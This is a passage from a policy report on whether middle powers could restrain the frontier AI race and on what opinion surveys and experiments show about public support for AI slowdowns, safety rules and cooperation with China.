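Middle powers are states with some international influence but much less than the United States or China. Muhammad Amir argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, written for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that they cannot enforce a pause but can convene rivals, draft rules and give those rules legitimacy. He doubts that either rival would trust the other to pause, so he recommends rules that benefit a state whatever its rivals do, such as human authorisation of lethal force and direct lines for use in a crisis. Middle powers could propose neutral wording for rules that the rivals would not want to accept from each other.

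The diplomacy of 2026 only partly fits this argument. The United States proposed the incident channel to China directly, without a neutral drafter. The United States and Russia also resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, which suggests that human control over lethal force is not plainly in every army's interest. Commanders may, however, want control of their own weapons and still object to a treaty defining what counts as control.

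Amir's central claim about the pause is harder to dispute. At a private meeting in Ottawa, an unnamed adviser said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, "nothing would happen", because the country lacks the chips to give the demand any force (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). The adviser concluded that Canada needed a coalition.

A proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr in effect answers Amir, though they did not write it as a reply. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-deployment testing and independent audits. Companies would then have a commercial reason to comply, even if Washington objected. Macron made a similar suggestion about the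 principles of the Paris Call.

The EU already sets conditions for market access through its AI Act, but a company it excluded could keep training models elsewhere. Lost sales would leave the company with less money for computing power, but only a very large coalition could reduce sales enough to stop the training. LaForge and Orr ask for audits rather than a pause, so their mechanism answers Amir's doubts about leverage but does not show that middle powers could stop the race.

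The chip supply chain is another source of leverage. The research institute MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe, argues that an agreement could work without every country if its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them, and cloud access. Some middle powers control important parts of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. These countries could slow the growth of computing power by withholding the machines and memory, but they could not switch off the chips the United States has already installed.

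The governments that might form a rival coalition also have strong reasons not to. ASML's sales are important to the Dutch economy, and an American measure to restrict China's access to chips has already met opposition in the Netherlands, according to The National. South Korea relies on the United States for its defence. In November 2026 it joined the American-led declaration on AI supply chains, as did Britain, which helps secure the leader's supplies. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Germany and the Netherlands were expected to follow.

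*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* contains the most drastic plan, an agreement whose members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions, up to full economic isolation, and in extreme cases claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members represented at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. By a rough calculation, the EU and India together would just pass both thresholds.

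The United States could undermine the plan by pressuring members one at a time, with tariffs or threats to withdraw security guarantees, until some of them left. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would also discourage governments from joining. The plan could work only if its members feared superintelligence more than a break with Washington. Governments that have so far signed appeals that carry no sanctions do not seem close to that point.

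*The Closing Window* (2026) assumes that an agreement to restrain AI could plausibly be built around the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) likewise says that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both powers.

### Requests for safety and requests for access

Developing countries ask for safety measures, such as testing models before release, but they more often ask for access to chips, models, data or trained people. When African governments adopted a joint declaration on AI in Kigali in April 2025, its most prominent feature was a planned $60 billion fund for computing power, skills and companies. The wide support for China's UN resolution on capacity-building reflects the same priority.

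Some developing countries have also backed safety measures that bring them no technology. Kenya and South Africa signed the Nordic appeal, and Kenya was a founding member of the network of institutes. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados argued that only governments willing to legislate could restrain the concentration of power in AI. She was more concerned about who controls the models than about how fast they improve.

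The two kinds of request often appear in one document. The leaders who signed the Nordic appeal want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and access to expertise and trusted evaluation for all regions. A country that could test a model itself would be safer and would also learn a good deal about how such models work, so outsiders cannot easily tell which benefit attracted its government.

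Rich states far behind the frontier also want access to AI technology. In March 2026 Canada and Norway agreed to explore expanding their computing power and working together on frontier models designed for safety (Government of Canada, *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026). Britain's agreement with Norway covers safety testing, computing power and joint development of military AI. The difference between rich and poor countries is therefore partly financial, since Norway can pay for data centres while many African governments have to ask for finance.

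### Why distant followers have not proposed a slowdown

Distant followers have together produced more safety initiatives than the United States and China, but there are more than 190 such countries, and most have proposed nothing, whereas the United States and China have each made several proposals. Britain, France, Norway and Finland are exceptions, but they have experienced diplomats and money for research, neither of which comes from being far behind the frontier.

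These states' proposals are more consistent. Their governments favour safety initiatives but have not called for a slowdown. Those calls have come from companies, researchers and commentators. For example, *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, calls a slowdown an immediate goal and urges middle powers to pool their resources. Neither the leaders who signed the Nordic appeal nor Burnham proposed anything comparable.

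These states' reluctance to support a slowdown is surprising, because it would stop little AI development of their own. Many of the same governments support binding rules on autonomous weapons despite American and Russian opposition, so fear of offending a great power cannot fully explain their reluctance. A better explanation is that they want the benefits of frontier AI. Ireland has no use for a weapon that selects its own targets, but its hospitals and companies could use next year's models, and a slowdown would delay those for everyone.

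These governments may also have stayed quiet because they think proposing a slowdown is futile, as the adviser in Ottawa did, or because they depend too heavily on American technology and protection to propose one. An American offer to slow down would help show why they had stayed quiet. If futility or dependence had held them back, many would probably endorse the offer quickly. If they mainly wanted better AI, they would first ask what access they would have to existing models.

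## What opinion surveys and survey experiments show

A government that agrees to restrain AI has to defend the decision at home. Voters who think their country is ahead may believe that a slowdown would waste its lead, or that the lead is large enough to allow one. Voters who think it is behind may see a slowdown as accepting defeat, or as a way out of a race they expect to lose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians cite the race with China to oppose regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, wanted to beat China through innovation instead of European-style rules. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that talk of a race makes it hard for leaders to pursue cooperation without seeming to give up an advantage.

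### Who Americans think is ahead

The United States leads on most measures of frontier AI, but few Americans think so. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 US adults conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026. Asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36 per cent chose China and 12 per cent the United States. Another 18 per cent thought the two were about equal, and 33 per cent were not sure.

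A British consultancy, Public First, got a very different answer in a poll published the same month. According to Futurism, 51 per cent of its American respondents thought the United States was leading, 24 per cent chose China and 25 per cent didn't know. These figures add up to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for an answer of "about equal", but that cannot explain the whole difference. Even if everyone who gave Pew that answer had chosen the United States instead, China would still have led by 36 per cent to 30. The rest of the difference probably comes from the wording or the samples. Many people have no firm view on the subject, so small changes in a question can change their answers.

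Elsewhere, many people believe China leads. South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) reports that in a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, respondents in 11 countries saw China as ahead.

Pew's results also allow a rough test of whether people who think their country is behind care less about winning. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think the United States leads (17 per cent to 9) and more likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (54 per cent to 34). Men were also more likely than women to hold each view. This fits the idea that people who think their country is ahead care more about staying ahead, but Republicans and Democrats also disagree about China, regulation and President Trump, and any of these disagreements could produce the same pattern.

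### How wording changes the answer

In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 American adults to rate how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 37 per cent gave a 10 and 72 per cent gave at least a 6. The figures for concern about Chinese leadership were almost identical. RAND concluded that the public strongly agreed with the administration's wish to win the race.

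Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that 43 per cent of respondents called American leadership extremely or very important, and another 34 per cent called it somewhat important. The total of 77 per cent is close to the 72 per cent on the upper part of RAND's scale. Much of the apparent gap between 43 and 72 per cent therefore depends on which answers each organisation put in its headline.

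Neither question mentioned the possible downsides of leadership. The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive. A majority in that survey also supported keeping the American lead and slowing China down.

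These answers are consistent with RAND's, because a person can want to win the race and still put safety first. The April question also described losing the lead only as a possibility. Voters who were certain that China would take the lead might have answered differently.

Other pollsters have asked about pauses or speed. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* is based on a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025. Vigers and Lall report a 2025 Gallup survey in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked about speed twice, the second time after respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader.

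| Survey | What respondents had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | A temporary pause until stronger regulations are in place; no rival mentioned | 67% for, 16% against |
| Vigers and Lall | Safety rules against faster development; no rival mentioned | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Swartz | Stricter rules against a possible loss of the lead to China | A majority for rules |
| America's New Majority Project | Limits against speed, after considering Chinese leadership | 50% for limits, 33% for speed |

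Support for limits is lower when respondents have just thought about China, at 50 per cent rather than 80, but it still exceeds support for speed. The questions also differ in other ways, so the 30-point difference does not measure the effect of thinking about China.

Survey answers can depend as much on the alternative policy offered as on the rival. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. Verasight did not offer its respondents such standards as an alternative to a pause, so some of the 67 per cent who supported a pause might have been satisfied with strict rules.

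Survey questions about international cooperation also differ in which countries the United States would cooperate with. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55 per cent supported coordinating standards with allies and 26 per cent opposed it. Majorities of both parties also supported restricting exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. None of these results shows how many Americans would accept a slowdown that bound both the United States and China.

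### Experiments on the race with China

An experiment can separate the effect of an argument from the views people already hold, by showing it to a randomly chosen group. The best-known one on this subject appears in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a report from January 2019. All 2,000 American participants learned that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the two countries. One group learned nothing more, and each of the others also read one of three short news articles:

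- **National advantage:** a senior security official argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China.
- **Danger of war:** Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
- **Common humanity:** the article gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then rated two statements. The first called for more investment in military AI so that the United States would not fall behind, even if this made the race worse. The second called for cooperation with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

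On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. Musk's warning was the only message with a clear effect. GovAI estimated that it lowered agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. None of the three messages significantly raised support for cooperation. The article quoting Hawking mentioned the same danger as Musk's warning but did not reduce support for military investment, so the effect may have depended on who gave the warning or how it was worded.

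Many participants saw no conflict between the two policies. Their views of one were almost unrelated to their views of the other (correlation −0.05). The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.12, among those who read Musk's warning (GovAI, *Appendix C*). GovAI concluded that campaigners against an arms race need to explain how military investment could make cooperation less likely.

The experiment predates ChatGPT, and most participants had probably never thought about frontier AI. It also varied the argument rather than the country's position. The belief that China is at least level with America is older than the present race. In a separate question, GovAI asked each person to rate either American or Chinese AI research, and 46 per cent rated American research above average or the best in the world, while 52 per cent said the same of Chinese research.

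A later Gallup survey comes closer to testing what happens when people imagine being behind. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 48 per cent opposed it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first, support rose to 53 per cent and opposition fell to 32 per cent. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The Axios headline names China, but Gallup asked about other nations in general.

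The survey by America's New Majority Project found a shift in the same direction. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent after respondents considered China leading in AI. Some of them may have guessed the purpose of the second question, and no separate group answered it without the prompt.

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked a question that assumed the United States had an advantage in AI. TIME reported that half of the 1,040 respondents wanted to use that advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23 per cent wanted to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Support for racing was lower in this survey than in the one that raised the prospect of being overtaken, but the two surveys used different questions and samples.

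These results suggest that the thought of falling behind makes Americans somewhat more willing to race, the opposite of what the report's main hypothesis predicts. For weapons, it turned minority support for racing into majority support, but limits remained more popular for AI in general. A better test would randomly tell some respondents that their country was ahead and others that it was behind, then ask both groups about the same reciprocal slowdown. No published study appears to have done this in the United States or China.

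### Publics in trailing countries

The best comparison between countries comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers could therefore estimate how much each feature changed a proposal's chance of being chosen.

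People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules, while people in China preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Those five countries are all far behind the frontier, so the result fits the prediction that weaker states want rules that bind stronger ones. It does not fit a simple contrast between the leader, the United States, and everyone else, because people in China, the close follower, were the least interested in international rules.

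Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that opinion reflects each country's competitive position, as it does in trade politics. But China and the United States are also great powers used to making their own rules, which could explain their answers equally well. The effect was also small. Across all seven countries, making a proposal international raised its chances by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 for putting safety first. The proposals also regulated particular uses of AI, so a preference for international rules does not imply support for slower development.

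The Chinese answers on safety were less clear than those from other countries. Support for regulating AI was among the highest in the survey, but the preference for safety over innovation was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents also seem to expect more from AI than Americans do. In a 47-country KPMG survey cited by Lawfare, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Beijing is therefore probably under less public pressure than Washington to slow AI development.

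More general surveys suggest that the Chinese public would tolerate cooperation with the United States. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, found in spring 2025 that only 17 per cent saw the United States as a friend, but a majority favoured a mixture of cooperation and containment. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, based partly on 2,506 respondents in late 2025, reports that the public sees the United States as a threat but thinks China could still cooperate with it. Neither result concerns AI, and people in a one-party state may be reluctant to contradict official policy, even in an anonymous survey.

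Public support for military AI seems to depend less on a country's place in the AI race than on the threats its people perceive. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in January 2026. It asked about six uses, from systems that advise commanders to weapons that kill without human control. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries, including the United States, the leader in AI, and China, its close follower. Differences between countries were moderate. In Europe, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, as were people in Britain and the United States who trusted the United States.

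### From opinion to government decisions

Governments often act against the preferences that these surveys record. The Trump administration has resisted binding rules on AI, although polls have repeatedly found majorities in favour of them. Indians and Brazilians favoured international regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, but neither India nor Brazil was among the original signatories of the Nordic appeal in September 2026. People may support a measure when a pollster describes it and still base their vote on prices or immigration. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 per cent expected AI to become a more important political issue, which suggests that politicians may find such preferences harder to ignore in future.

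Mistaken beliefs about who leads could help or hinder an agreement. If voters think China is ahead, an American president could present a mutual slowdown as a way to restrain China. Opponents could tell the same voters that a slowdown would make China's lead permanent. The Gallup result on weapons suggests that the opponents' argument might be effective, at least where people see AI mainly as a military matter.

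Nearly all these surveys measure what people would accept. They cover little about whether a government should make the first offer, and even less about compliance. A voter might support a slowdown that both sides observe, but want to abandon it after learning that the rival was about to catch up.
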